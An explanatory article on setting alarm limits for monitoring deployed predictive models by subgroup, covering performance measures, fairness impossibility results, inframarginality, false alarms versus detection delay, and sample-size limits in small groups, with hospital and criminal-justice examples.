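# Choosing alert thresholds for monitoring deployed models by subgroup

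## What a subgroup alarm has to decide

Subgroup monitoring tracks how well a deployed predictive model works for particular groups of people and raises an alarm when the model serves one group worse than it should. A subgroup is a set of people who share one or more recorded or estimated attributes, such as sex, race, age band or insurance status. These models turn data about a person into a score, such as a surgical patient's risk of developing pneumonia, and staff act on that score.

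Lenders, employers and hospitals use models of this kind, and much of the published evidence on monitoring comes from hospitals. Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, found that 71% of US acute-care hospitals used predictive AI in 2024. Of those hospitals, 74% had evaluated models for bias, but only 57% had done so for all or most of their models. Similarly, 79% had evaluated or monitored models after deployment, but only 58% had done so for all or most of them.

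### Why one overall figure, or one early check, is not enough

An overall performance figure is an average, and the largest group contributes most to it. In *Emerging algorithmic bias*, Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025) built models of surgical complications from the records of the US Department of Veterans Affairs. Their pneumonia model flagged 72% of the patients who went on to develop pneumonia. That share was about 18 percentage points lower among women than among men, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of values consistent with the data) of 1 to 34 points. Women accounted for under 8% of the operations and developed pneumonia less often than men, so the cases the model missed among them barely changed the overall figure.

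An organisation can look for such differences before release, but its test data may contain few members of the subgroup. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, reviewed the AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared by December 2025. Most of the supporting studies were observational, with small, homogeneous patient groups and limited subgroup analyses.

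Conditions also change after release. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* (Feng, Phillips and colleagues, 2022) lists shifts in patient mix, clinical practice and treatment options among the documented causes of declining performance. Davis and colleagues describe a sepsis model that began to issue 43% more alerts early in the coronavirus pandemic, which led staff to disable it temporarily. Their own surgical models declined more slowly. Over ten years of quarterly checks, the difference in accuracy (the share of all predictions that are right) between women and men widened for all three complications the models predicted. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review in which only 9% of FDA-registered AI tools had a plan for surveillance after release.

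### The basic measures

Most performance measures come from a single table, which sets the model's flags against what later happened to each person.

| | Has the outcome | Does not have the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| **Model flags the person** | true positives (TP) | false positives (FP) |
| **Model does not flag the person** | false negatives (FN) | true negatives (TN) |

The people in the left-hand column are the positives: they turn out to have the outcome, whether or not the model flagged them. Writing N for everyone in the table, the measures are:

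- base rate = (TP + FN) / N, the share of the subgroup that has the outcome;
- sensitivity = TP / (TP + FN), the share of positives whom the model flags;
- false positive rate = FP / (FP + TN), the share of people without the outcome whom the model flags;
- positive predictive value (PPV) = TP / (TP + FP), the share of flagged people who have the outcome.

Sensitivity and PPV have the same numerator but matter to different people. A patient with the disease cares about sensitivity, the chance that the model will catch it, while a nurse who responds to a flag cares about PPV, the chance that the flagged patient is ill.

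Calibration is agreement between predicted risk and observed frequency. The table gives the observed frequency, which is the base rate, but the predicted risk has to come from the model's scores. If the model gives a subgroup an average risk of 15% and 15% of its members have the outcome, the model is calibrated on average for that subgroup. A stricter check repeats the comparison within bands of risk, because overestimates among low-risk people can cancel underestimates among high-risk people.

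A gap is the difference in any of these measures between two subgroups. When base rates differ, a model generally cannot close every gap at once, which is one reason the choice of measure matters.

The running example is a made-up hospital whose model scores two groups of patients each month. At release, the model performs equally well in both groups by two of the measures above.

| | Group A | Group B |
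|---|---|---|
| Patients per month | 2,000 | 300 |
| Base rate | 20% | 10% |
| Positives per month | 400 | 30 |
| Sensitivity at release | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| False positive rate at release | 0.10 | 0.10 |

### The cutoff and the alarm limit

In the literature, "threshold" can mean two different numbers. The cutoff, which the hospital applies many times a day, is the model score above which it flags a patient. The alarm limit is the value at which a monitoring statistic, such as the current gap in sensitivity, triggers an alarm about the model itself. That statistic is based on the model's record over a period of time.

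*P-WIN deployment* (Tweedy, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a cutoff for P-WIN, a model that scores children in the intensive care unit of the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia every 30 minutes for their risk of critical deterioration, such as a cardiac arrest. The team set the cutoff, or "alert threshold", in advance at the score where the model had caught 80% of deterioration events in records from 2021 and 2022. During a 90-day trial in early 2026, in which the model ran live but clinicians did not see its output, it caught 73% at the same cutoff. The cutoff determines which children the model flags, but the hospital needs a separate alarm limit to decide whether a fall from 80% to 73% is a concern. Moving the cutoff would raise or lower sensitivity and the false positive rate together, so a hospital that changes it also has to reset the baseline figures for judging later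 performance.

### Five choices behind an alarm

To set an alarm limit, an organisation has to choose a measure, a comparison, a margin, a required strength of evidence and a response.

The choice of performance measure can change which subgroup the model appears to serve worse. In the veterans' data, the pneumonia model had much lower sensitivity for women than for men, yet its accuracy was 9 points higher for women. Pneumonia was rare, so accuracy mostly reflected how often the model correctly identified patients without it, which it did better for women. Over the following decade, the calibration gap between the sexes narrowed while the accuracy gap grew. *The ethics of data mining in healthcare* calls the selection of a fairness measure a policy choice, because the trade-offs in critical-care triage differ from those in screening. In practice, the consequences of an error are a reasonable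 guide. Sensitivity is the natural measure when missed cases do the most harm, but PPV is more suitable when each flag triggers expensive work.

The comparison can be with another subgroup, with the subgroup's own past, or with a fixed standard. Let M be the chosen measure (higher meaning better), δ the tolerated difference and s a minimum standard. For group B, the condition that the alarm is meant to detect is then one of these:

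- worse than another subgroup: M(A, now) − M(B, now) > δ
- worse than its own past: M(B, at release) − M(B, now) > δ
- below a fixed standard: M(B, now) < s

Dolin and colleagues formulate the second and third comparisons as hypothesis tests of a model's overall performance, and tests of the same form can be applied to a subgroup. Each comparison can miss a problem. Comparing A with B doesn't reveal deterioration that affects everyone equally. Comparing group B with its own past doesn't reveal that the model served it badly from the first day, and a fixed standard can miss a steep fall that ends above it.

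Differences in who the patients are can also distort the comparison. *Paradoxical inflation of prediction model performance measures in minority patient subgroups* examines a model of persistent opioid use after surgery that appeared to work substantially better for Black patients, who made up under 5% of the sample, than for White patients. The difference shrank once the researchers matched the two groups on patient characteristics. Comparisons with the past can be distorted in a similar way. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* (Davis, Walsh and Matheny, 2022) reports on a live model of suicide risk at Vanderbilt University Medical Center. At first, staff had to screen a median of 19 flagged patients to find one who had the outcome. From February 2021, the monthly median jumped to 136. The medical center had started applying the model to a much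 broader set of patients; among the original kind of patient, the median was still only 22. An alarm on PPV would have fired, and would have been right to if the extra screening mattered, but a search for a fault in the model would have found little.

The margin, written δ above, is the smallest gap or decline that the organisation considers worth acting on. Dolin and colleagues tie it to what counts as a clinically meaningful drop, so setting it requires a judgement about consequences that cannot be derived from statistics. *Early radiology reports and ECG machine measurements* used fixed margins to audit a model that predicts death within 30 days among intensive-care patients. It flagged a subgroup when the AUROC (the chance that the model scores a random patient who dies above a random patient who survives) was more than 0.03 below the overall value, or when predicted and observed risk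 differed by more than 0.02. Patients aged 80 or older met the first criterion, with an AUROC of 0.853 against 0.897 overall. The audit flagged five subgroups in all, though the uncertainty intervals for the smaller ones overlapped the overall figure.

That overlap is why an alarm should require a certain strength of evidence as well as a margin. Performance figures vary from month to month even when nothing is wrong, and they vary more in small subgroups. Feng and colleagues borrow two terms from industrial quality control. Common-cause variation is ordinary and unavoidable, while special-cause variation comes from an unexpected change in the system. An alarm should respond to special-cause variation. The margin sets how big a difference has to be, and the strength of evidence sets how sure the organisation must be that the difference is real. Both are needed because a trivial difference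 can be statistically certain when there is enough data, and a serious one can look like chance when there is little.

The P-WIN trial is an example of the grave kind. The model caught 83% of deterioration events among white children and 57% among Black children. By the team's statistical test, a difference at least that large would arise about 7% of the time if the model were equally sensitive for both groups. This misses the usual 5% standard, and Tweedy and colleagues reported that the model "exhibited fairness across demographic subgroups". They also acknowledged that the small number of events limits any firm conclusion. The second statement fits their data better. A 26-point gap that narrowly misses statistical significance is not evidence of equal performance, and a hospital that treated it as such would be choosing, perhaps without noticing, to prefer missed faults to false alarms.

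The response to an alarm is one of the choices because it determines how serious a false alarm is. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), a review of monitoring practice, distinguishes automatic detection, which compares a metric with a fixed threshold, from the later analysis, in which people work out the cause and severity. If an alarm only sends an analyst to look at the data, the hospital can make it fairly sensitive. If it switches the model off, every patient loses whatever benefit the model brings, so the hospital should require more evidence first.

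Somebody also needs the power to act. In a November talk, Marcus Schabacker, head of the healthcare-safety nonprofit ECRI, asked, "Who has the authority?" Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) adds that a hospital should name the people who can override a tool immediately, suspend it across a unit, and declare it safe to use again. There is little guidance on subgroup gaps in particular. Davis, Walsh and Matheny listed whether and when a change in fairness warrants pausing a tool among their open questions. ECRI (2026) announced on 3 December that the FDA had given it a contract to monitor how AI devices perform in real use, which may lead to more practical guidance.

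### False alarms and detection delay

An alarm can be false, meaning it fires when no gap or decline exceeds the margin, or it can come late or never. Detection delay is the time, or the number of observations, between the start of a fault and the alarm.

For a given stream of data, reducing false alarms tends to delay the detection of real faults. Suppose the hospital tracks a statistic that rises as evidence of a fault in group B builds up. The statistic also rises now and then by chance. A high alarm limit keeps most of these chance rises from setting off the alarm, but a real fault then takes more patients, and therefore more time, to push the statistic over the limit. A low limit catches the fault sooner but causes more false alarms.

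*KAISEN* (2026), which describes a system for auditing clinical risk models by subgroup, measured this effect by deliberately introducing faults. In six test runs, raising the alarm limit from 4 to 6 to 8 standard deviations increased the average delay from 1.25 to 1.75 to 5.25 monitoring windows. These averages somewhat understate the delay under a strict limit because they include only runs in which the alarm eventually fired. The strictest limit produced no false alarms, but *KAISEN* warns against treating it as the best setting because a degraded model keeps scoring patients until the alarm fires. It recommends weighing the clinical harm of delay against the work that false alarms create.

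False alarms take up staff time and can also make staff less likely to respond to real faults. A monitor repeats its check every week or month, often for many measures, so a false alarm rate that is small for a single check adds up. (For this reason engineers often describe an alarm by its average run length, the expected number of observations between false alarms while the model is working as intended.) *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026) describes the result as alarm fatigue, in which engineers start to ignore the signals or turn them off. A real fault can then go unnoticed indefinitely, however low the alarm limit is.

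With more data per month, the hospital could reduce both false alarms and delay, but it cannot recruit extra patients into group B just for monitoring. Splitting the patients more finely, say by sex and age band within group B, leaves even less data in each stream. Dolin and colleagues therefore count subgroup detail among the things an organisation must trade off, along with false alarms, delay and the expense of finding out each patient's true outcome.

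## Which gaps appear when base rates differ

The hospital's model has the same sensitivity and false positive rate in both groups, yet a flagged patient in group B is much less likely to have the outcome. In a typical month the model flags 480 patients in group A, of whom 320 have the outcome, so PPV is 0.67. In group B it flags 51 patients, of whom 24 have the outcome, so PPV is 0.47. The difference comes entirely from the base rates, which are 20% in group A and 10% in group B. An alarm on the PPV gap with a margin of 0.05 would fire soon after release and keep firing indefinitely, even though the model has no fault, and collecting more data would only strengthen the evidence for the gap.

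### How the base rate ties the measures together

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, set out the arithmetic behind this. Write p for a group's base rate and N for its size. The group has pN positives and (1 − p)N other members, so:

- TP = sensitivity × pN
- FP = false positive rate × (1 − p)N

The ratio (1 − PPV)/PPV is the number of false positives for each true positive, FP/TP. Putting the two lines above into that ratio and rearranging gives Chouldechova's identity:

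false positive rate = sensitivity × [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV]

If two groups have the same PPV but different base rates, they must differ in sensitivity, false positive rate or both, unless the model makes no false positives. The hospital's model would need a false positive rate of 0.044 in group B, less than half of group A's, to reach a PPV of 0.67 there with sensitivity still at 0.80. Raising sensitivity alone would not be enough, because even if the model flagged all 30 positives in group B, it would still have 27 false positives and PPV would be only 0.53.

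Chouldechova's example was COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores criminal defendants on their risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica reported that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to get a high-risk label. Northpointe, the developer, replied that a high-risk label was equally likely to be right for both races, meaning that PPV was equal. Both claims matched the data. In the records from Broward County, Florida, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so with equal PPV the error rates had to differ. A monitoring team following ProPublica's reasoning would set an alarm on gaps in error rates, while one following Northpointe's would set it on the PPV gap. With base rates like these, if both alarms had small margins, at least one would fire permanently.

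The identity also explains how comparing a group only with its own past can cause a false alarm. Suppose group B's base rate falls from 10% to 7%, perhaps because the hospital starts to admit milder cases, while sensitivity and the false positive rate stay the same. The group now has 21 positives a month. The model catches about 17 of them and flags about 28 other patients, so PPV drops from 0.47 to about 0.38 though the model is unchanged. Staff do have extra work, as with the suicide-risk model at Vanderbilt, but it comes from a change in the patients.

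A hospital that wants to watch PPV without this effect can rearrange the identity:

[PPV/(1 − PPV)] ÷ [p/(1 − p)] = sensitivity / false positive rate

The right-hand side is 8 for group A and for group B, both at release and after group B's base rate has fallen. The correction works only if the two error rates stay the same when the base rate changes, and often they don't.

### The theorem for risk scores

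Chouldechova's identity concerns flags, so it applies at one cutoff at a time. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a parallel result for the scores themselves. They set three conditions:

- calibration within groups: in each group, among people who receive a score of v, a share v have the outcome;
- balance for the positive class: positives receive the same average score in both groups;
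- balance for the negative class: people without the outcome receive the same average score in both groups.

The theorem is that a score can meet all three conditions only if the groups have equal base rates or the available data allow perfect prediction.

A few lines of algebra show why. Let x be the average score of positives and y the average score of everyone else. Calibration means that a group's average score equals its base rate, so px + (1 − p)y = p, or

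y = [p/(1 − p)] × (1 − x)

The two balance conditions require x and y to be the same in both groups. The equation is y = 0.25(1 − x) for group A and y = 0.11(1 − x) for group B. Both hold only when x = 1 and y = 0, so every positive must score 1 and everyone else must score 0. If the base rates were equal, the two equations would be identical and many pairs of x and y would satisfy them. A score could then meet the conditions and still be useless, for instance by giving every patient the base rate.

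Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a score can nearly meet all three conditions only if base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) cites proofs that equal error rates also conflict with a weaker form of calibration, and that any two of calibration, equal error rates and equal shares flagged are incompatible. These results assume fixed base rates. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) relaxes that assumption, since people may change their behaviour in response to a model's decisions.

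### Why a calibrated score can have unequal error rates

The running example was built to have equal error rates in both groups, but a good model will often have unequal ones. A second made-up score gives each patient a risk of 5%, 30% or 80%, and these risks are exactly right in both groups. The hospital flags everyone at 30% or above. Each group has 1,000 patients, with base rates of 20% and 10% as before.

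| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with a score of 5% (of whom positive) | 600 (30) | 840 (42) |
| Patients with a score of 30% (of whom positive) | 300 (90) | 140 (42) |
| Patients with a score of 80% (of whom positive) | 100 (80) | 20 (16) |
| Sensitivity | 0.85 | 0.58 |
| False positive rate | 0.29 | 0.11 |
| PPV | 0.43 | 0.36 |

Sensitivity differs by 27 points between the groups, even though the score means the same thing in both and the cutoff is the same. Most of group B's patients are at low risk, so a larger share of its actual positives come from the 5% band, where the model flags nobody. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reports a similar calculation for a calibrated score and base rates of 50% and 30%, in which no cutoff closed the gap in error rates.

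Economists call this the problem of inframarginality. The "margin" is the decision cutoff, not the margin of an alarm. Whether an organisation applies one standard to everybody depends on what happens to people near the cutoff, but sensitivity, false positive rate and PPV also average over people far from it. Gaebler and Goel (2024), in *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*, give a lending example: a bank lends to anyone in either group who is at least 50% likely to repay, yet 71% of borrowers in one group repay and 64% in the other. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (2016) found that the problem could make comparisons of success rates misleading in 4.5 million police stops in North Carolina. *Assessing racial inequality in COVID-19 testing with Bayesian threshold tests* (2020) raises it for the share of tests that come back positive,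 because infection rates were much higher in Black populations than in white ones.

In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) used this to argue against treating error-rate gaps as evidence of unfairness. In the Broward County data, police rearrested 21% of Black defendants and 12% of white defendants for violent offences. They fitted a risk model that ranked people about equally well in both groups, with an AUROC of 0.76 for Black defendants and 0.75 for white defendants. At a single cutoff of 25% risk, however, the false positive rate was much higher for Black defendants. The least harmful way to close that gap would be to set the cutoff at 17% for white defendants and 31% for Black defendants, so the court would detain white defendants whose risk fell between the two cutoffs and release Black defendants with the same risk.

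They also showed that a worse model can close the gap, which would stop an alert set on it from firing. When they blurred the scores of Black defendants, the false positive rates became equal at an AUROC of 0.57, barely better than guessing. A change in who enters the system can have a similar effect. If prosecutors began to charge many more Black people with minor drug offences, and courts released them as low-risk, the false positive rate for Black defendants would fall without any improvement in the model or in anyone's treatment.

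On this view, an organisation should apply one cutoff and focus on estimating risk accurately, so its monitor would check calibration by group. Neher and Wolfson (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance*, build their method around such a measure, the average of observed outcome minus predicted risk within a subgroup. They add that whether a difference counts as unfair depends on how people use the model.

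Calibration can miss serious problems, as Corbett-Davies and Goel acknowledge. A bank could score loan applicants by postcode alone, ignoring income and credit history. If default rates within each postcode were the same for both races, the scores would be calibrated, but the bank could still refuse creditworthy minority applicants who live in high-risk areas. In the three-band example, a model that gave every patient in group B a score of 10% would be calibrated but would catch none of the group's 100 positives. A calibration alarm should therefore be paired with a measure of how well the model separates positives from negatives. Corbett-Davies and Goel regard AUROC as a reasonable though imperfect choice, because it adjusts for differences in base rates.

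### Comparing patients at similar risk

In *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) studied the practice of breaking performance figures down by group. They asked what the best possible model would look like with unlimited, representative data, under several assumptions about how the groups differ. Optimal prediction did not guarantee equal performance across groups in any of these settings.

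Equal error rates followed in only one setting, where the disease looks the same in both groups but is rarer in one, and the model does not use group membership. The running example fits that description. Such a model has equal error rates but is miscalibrated, because the same symptoms imply a lower risk in the group where the disease is rarer, and a model that ignores the group will overstate that risk.

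Pfohl and colleagues propose adding a controlled comparison to the raw figures. The analyst picks a variable that might explain the gap, such as patients' characteristics or their risk scores, and reweights the whole population to match the subgroup's distribution of that variable. The analyst then compares the subgroup's performance with the reweighted population's. In the three-band example, with group A standing in for the whole population, the weights would put 84% of group A's patients in the lowest band, 14% in the middle and 2% at the top. Group A's sensitivity then becomes 0.58, the same as group B's, and the 27-point gap disappears.

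A real fault would still show after the adjustment. If 10% of the group B patients with a score of 5% were positive, the group would have 142 positives. The model would still catch 58 of them, so sensitivity would be 0.41 instead of the expected 0.58. When the adjustment controls for the risk score, this comparison tests whether people with equal scores have equal outcomes.

In simulations, the method behaved largely as the theory predicted. Pfohl and colleagues also tested it on US census data, with subgroups defined by race and ethnicity. Differences in people's recorded characteristics explained more of the performance gaps for a model predicting income above $50,000 than for one predicting enrolment in public health insurance, where they generally did not explain the gaps.

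But the adjustment can hide a bad model. If the outcome depends on patients' characteristics in the same way in every group, a model that ignores group membership will pass a comparison that controls for those characteristics, however poor its predictions are. It might predict badly for group B's typical patients because the training data contained few of them, and after adjustment, the resulting gap would look like an effect of those patients' characteristics. Pfohl and colleagues therefore recommend using the controlled comparison alongside the ordinary breakdown, which for a hospital would mean charting both the raw and the adjusted gap. They limit their argument to cases where the recorded outcomes can be trusted and accurate predictions serve fairness.

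Gaebler and Goel offer a check that needs less data. It indicates a double standard against a group only when the group receives the favourable decision less often and those who do receive it succeed more often. Where a flag brings extra care, the equivalent signs are a lower flag rate and a higher PPV. A score that understates group B's risk would tend to produce both, because its members would in effect face a higher cutoff. In the running example, group B has a lower flag rate (17% against 24%) but also a lower PPV, so the check correctly gives no evidence of a double standard.

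Gaebler and Goel proved that the inference is sound under an assumption that holds, roughly, when outcomes are equally hard to predict in each group. They found the assumption approximately true in data from lending, education and criminal justice. It is awkward for subgroup monitoring, because worse predictions for one group are one of the faults the monitor is meant to find.

### When near-equality is attainable

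The theorems rule out exact equality, but an alarm with a margin doesn't require it. In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) counted the combinations of sensitivity, false positive rate and PPV that satisfy the identity on a grid of whole percentage points. They found 3,640 when the groups' figures had to match exactly, all at equal base rates, and 199,314 when each figure could differ by up to 10 points. With a 5-point tolerance, solutions often existed for base rates up to 10 points apart and sometimes up to 20.

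They then searched five real datasets, covering 32 pairings of a prediction task with an attribute such as sex or race. For each pairing, they looked for a list of people to flag that kept all three measures within tolerance. At least one list size worked in 29 pairings. Low base rates made the search harder. No list worked for a Ukrainian language exam on which the outcome rates were 4% for girls and 11% for boys. For a model of travel time, base rates ran from 49% to 69% across racial groups, and lists covering anything from 5% to 55% of people worked.

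These results show that a suitable list exists, but not that a model could produce it, because the search used the true outcomes, which no model has when it makes its predictions. In the running example, the three gaps would all be within 5 points if the model made 14 false positives a month in group B instead of 27, with sensitivity unchanged. PPV would then be 0.63 in group B and 0.67 in group A, and the false positive rates would be 0.052 and 0.10. But this would require a substantially better model for group B, which the hospital can't get by moving the cutoff. The solution also leaves group A with nearly twice group B's false positive rate, which the 5-point margin allows because a margin in percentage points is lenient when the rates are small.

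Bell and colleagues' position supports monitoring several gaps at once, with a tolerance that the organisation agrees in advance with the people affected. This is sensible when base rates are close to each other or near 50%. For rare outcomes, the organisation should first use the identity to check whether its margins are compatible.

### Letting the harm choose the measure

*KAISEN* works through three kinds of hospital model to decide, from the consequences of each error, which gap should come first.

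A readmission model helps discharge planners decide who gets home nursing and early follow-up. If the model misses a high-risk patient, that person goes home without support, while a false positive takes some of a case manager's time. *KAISEN* therefore prioritizes the gap in miss rates, which is the same size as the gap in sensitivity.

Sepsis alerts require staff to go to the bedside immediately. *KAISEN* cites a study of septic shock in which each hour's delay in effective treatment was associated with a roughly 7.6% drop in survival, so missed cases again matter most. But excess flags are more dangerous here than in discharge planning, because staff who receive too many start to ignore the real ones. The hospital should therefore measure the gap in missed cases between subgroups at a fixed flag rate, so that it can't improve sensitivity just by flagging more people.

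Clinicians use the predicted probability of death in hospital when they allocate intensive care or talk to families about the goals of treatment. If the model overestimates this probability for one group, doctors could limit care for its members too early, even if it ranks them correctly. *KAISEN* therefore puts calibration by group first, including the error in the worst-calibrated band of risk. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* extends this reasoning to courts that use scores to detain people. It puts the false positive rate first because a false positive is someone detained who would not have offended.

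These choices rest on arguments about harm, and another hospital could reasonably choose differently. A hospital with very few home nurses might monitor the PPV of its readmission model, because each wasted visit means another patient goes without one.

Choosing by harm doesn't answer the inframarginality argument, and the two partly concern different things. In the three-band example, the model misses 42% of group B's positives and 15% of group A's. Corbett-Davies and Goel would point out that this is not evidence of a defect in the score, but the missed patients still go without care. A sensitivity gap can therefore justify an alarm about the service even when the adjusted gap shows nothing wrong with the model. The remedy might be a new test that identifies the high-risk patients among those who now score 5%.

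### The gap between groups or the group's own past

The remaining choice is what to compare the measure with. The table shows how four alarms, each with a margin of 0.05, would respond to the running example if there were no chance variation.

| What happens | PPV gap, A − B | Fall in B's PPV | Sensitivity gap, A − B | Fall in B's sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | fires (0.20) | no alarm | no alarm | no alarm |
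| B's base rate falls to 7% | fires (0.29) | fires (0.09) | no alarm | no alarm |
| B's sensitivity falls from 0.80 to 0.60 | fires (0.27) | fires (0.07) | fires (0.20) | fires (0.20) |
| B's sensitivity is 0.60 from the first day | fires (0.27) | no alarm | fires (0.20) | no alarm |

The alarm on the PPV gap fires in every row, so the hospital learns nothing from it. Both alarms triggered by a fall miss the disparity in the last row. The alarm on the sensitivity gap is correct in every row, but only because the subgroups in this example have equal error rates when nothing is wrong. With the three-band score, it would also fire permanently.

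People who mainly want to detect when a model deteriorates tend to prefer comparing its current performance with its past performance. *Detecting and Monitoring Bias for Subgroups in Breast Cancer Detection AI* (2025) charts changes in sensitivity against baseline performance when a subgroup's results deteriorate. Its simulations hold the share of positives in each batch at the subgroup's usual level, so a change in base rate cannot affect the chart. Dolin and colleagues suggest testing whether the relation between patients' characteristics and correct predictions has changed between two dates. This test can detect a decline in one subgroup even when overall performance is steady, but they leave open how best to identify that subgroup.

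A hospital's patient mix changes over time, and this affects comparisons with past performance. Suppose group B's patients in the three-band example become healthier, so that 93% of them score 5%, 6.5% score 30% and 0.5% score 80%. The base rate falls to 7% and the score remains exactly right, but sensitivity drops from 0.58 to 0.34. An alarm that compares the group's sensitivity with its past value would fire. The corrected PPV ratio from earlier in this section would rise from 5.1 to 6.7, which looks like an improvement although the score is no better than before. Reweighting the old patients to match the new ones, as in the controlled comparison between groups, would account for the whole change in both sensitivity and the corrected PPV ratio.

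*KAISEN* combines the two comparisons. Its monitor tracks the gap in error rates between patients who are uninsured or on Medicaid, the US public programme for people on low incomes, and patients with commercial insurance. It compares this gap with its average during a baseline period, so a widening gap causes an alarm but a constant difference in base rates does not. The drawback is that any unfairness in the baseline period counts as normal.

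An organisation that monitors change should therefore examine the starting gap separately, before the baseline becomes the standard. At release, the hospital could compare the raw and adjusted gaps, decide which differences it will accept, and set a minimum sensitivity for group B regardless of the baseline. During monitoring, it should chart each group's base rate and score distribution next to the performance measure. If PPV falls along with the base rate while calibration holds, staff should look first at who is being admitted. If patients with the same scores start to have worse outcomes than before, the model becomes the more likely cause.

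## How much a small subgroup can show

The comparison of alarms above left out chance variation, which in a small subgroup can be larger than the gap the hospital is looking for. Suppose group B's true sensitivity stays at 0.80. The model might still catch 27 of the group's 30 positives in one month and 21 of 30 in the next, so the measured sensitivity would fall from 0.90 to 0.70 by chance alone.

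### Positives are the sample

Sensitivity is a share of positives, so patients without the outcome add nothing to its estimate. Group B has 300 patients a month, but its sample for sensitivity is 30. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, give variance formulas for the common measures. For a group of n patients with base rate p and sensitivity S, their formula leads to:

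standard error = √[S(1 − S) / (n × p)]

The standard error is the typical distance between an estimate and the true value, and n × p is the number of positives. For one month of the running example:

- group A: √(0.80 × 0.20 / 400) = 0.020
- group B: √(0.80 × 0.20 / 30) = 0.073
- the gap between them: √(0.020² + 0.073²) = 0.076

Almost all the uncertainty comes from group B. Unlimited data on group A would only reduce the last figure to 0.073.

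Other measures have different denominators. The false positive rate uses group B's 270 patients without the outcome, so its standard error is only 0.018. PPV uses the 51 flagged patients and has a standard error of about 0.07. A hospital can therefore have a fairly precise estimate of one error rate for a subgroup but a very imprecise estimate of the other.

### Fixed margins in small groups

A simple alarm fires whenever group B's monthly sensitivity is more than 10 points below group A's. If there is no true gap, the observed gap varies around zero with a standard error of 7.6 points, so the alarm threshold is 1.32 standard errors from zero. By the normal approximation, the alarm then fires by chance in about 9% of months. Over twelve independent months, the probability of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.907¹², or about 69%. An exact binomial calculation gives 9.7% of months and 70% of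 years.

The rule also misses real faults. If the true gap is 10 points, the observed gap exceeds 10 points in only about half of months. If the true gap is 20 points, the rule still fails to alert in about one month in seven.

Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, found that a fixed 10-point limit on gaps in the share of favourable decisions can both raise false alarms and miss real gaps. They split two public datasets at random 20 times, retraining and auditing a model each time. For one small group in the COMPAS data, the fixed limit signalled unfairness in roughly half the splits, while a statistical test never did. For one large group in US census data, the gap stayed under 10 points, but the test showed it was real. Fixed limits are common despite these errors, and one example is the four-fifths rule in US employment practice.

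Ferrara and colleagues would replace the fixed limit with a test of whether the gap is zero. The test accounts for noise, but the organisation also needs a margin to avoid alarms about trivial gaps.

### The minimum detectable gap

The minimum detectable gap is the smallest true gap that a given amount of data would reveal with a stated probability. A common choice is a two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the gap. The test requires the observed gap to be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. For the observed gap to pass that point 80% of the time, the true gap has to lie another 0.84 standard errors beyond it. So:

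minimum detectable gap = (1.96 + 0.84) × standard error of the gap

For one month of the running example, the smallest drop the test can reliably detect is 2.80 × 0.076, or about 21 percentage points. If Group B's sensitivity fell from 0.80 to 0.65, the test would miss the drop more often than not.

The standard error shrinks with the square root of the amount of data, so halving the detectable gap takes four times as long. To detect a gap of 10 points, the hospital needs about (21.2/10)² = 4.5 months of data. The true figure is closer to five months, because estimates of sensitivity vary slightly more when the true value is 0.70 than when it is 0.80.

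That is the time needed to show that the gap isn't zero. Singh and colleagues let the auditor specify a tolerated gap, and the test then has to show that the true gap exceeds it. The formula uses the difference between the two. If the true gap is 10 points and the tolerated gap is 5, the hospital has to detect a difference of 5 points, which takes about 18 months.

When staff must review records to establish each patient's outcome, their formula also gives the most efficient way to divide the reviews, which is in proportion to how variable the measure is in each group. In the running example, about 59% of reviews should go to group B, though it has only 13% of patients. Detecting a 10-point gap would then take about 3,700 reviews instead of 10,400. But 2,100 of them would have to be of group B patients, and the hospital sees only 300 a month, so collecting the sample would take seven months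 instead of four and a half.

### Why the largest gap is too large

With more than two groups, many dashboards show the difference between the best and worst groups. That figure overstates the true gap, because the top group has usually had some good luck and the bottom group some bad luck.

If five groups each have 30 positives and a true sensitivity of 0.80, each group's measured sensitivity has a standard error of 0.073. The expected range of five draws from a normal distribution is 2.33 standard deviations, so the gap between the highest and lowest measured sensitivity averages 2.33 × 0.073, or about 17 points. By an exact binomial calculation, an alarm that fires when this gap exceeds 10 points would fire in 78% of months.

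Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, examined six summaries of the differences between groups, including the largest difference, the largest ratio and the variance. They proved that some are biased upward and showed by simulation that all six are. In the simulations, they divided 5,000 people evenly into 5 to 150 groups, and the bias grew with the number of groups. An organisation could therefore conclude that its model is less fair by language than by age merely because there are more languages than age groups.

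On average, the observed variance between groups exceeds the true variance by the average squared standard error. Lum and colleagues correct this bias by subtracting that term and setting any negative result to zero. Suppose the five groups have 30 positives each, and the model catches 21, 23, 24, 25 and 27 of them. The largest gap in sensitivity is 20 points, and the standard deviation is 7.5 points. The correction reduces the standard deviation to 1.9 points, so nearly all the spread is what chance would produce.

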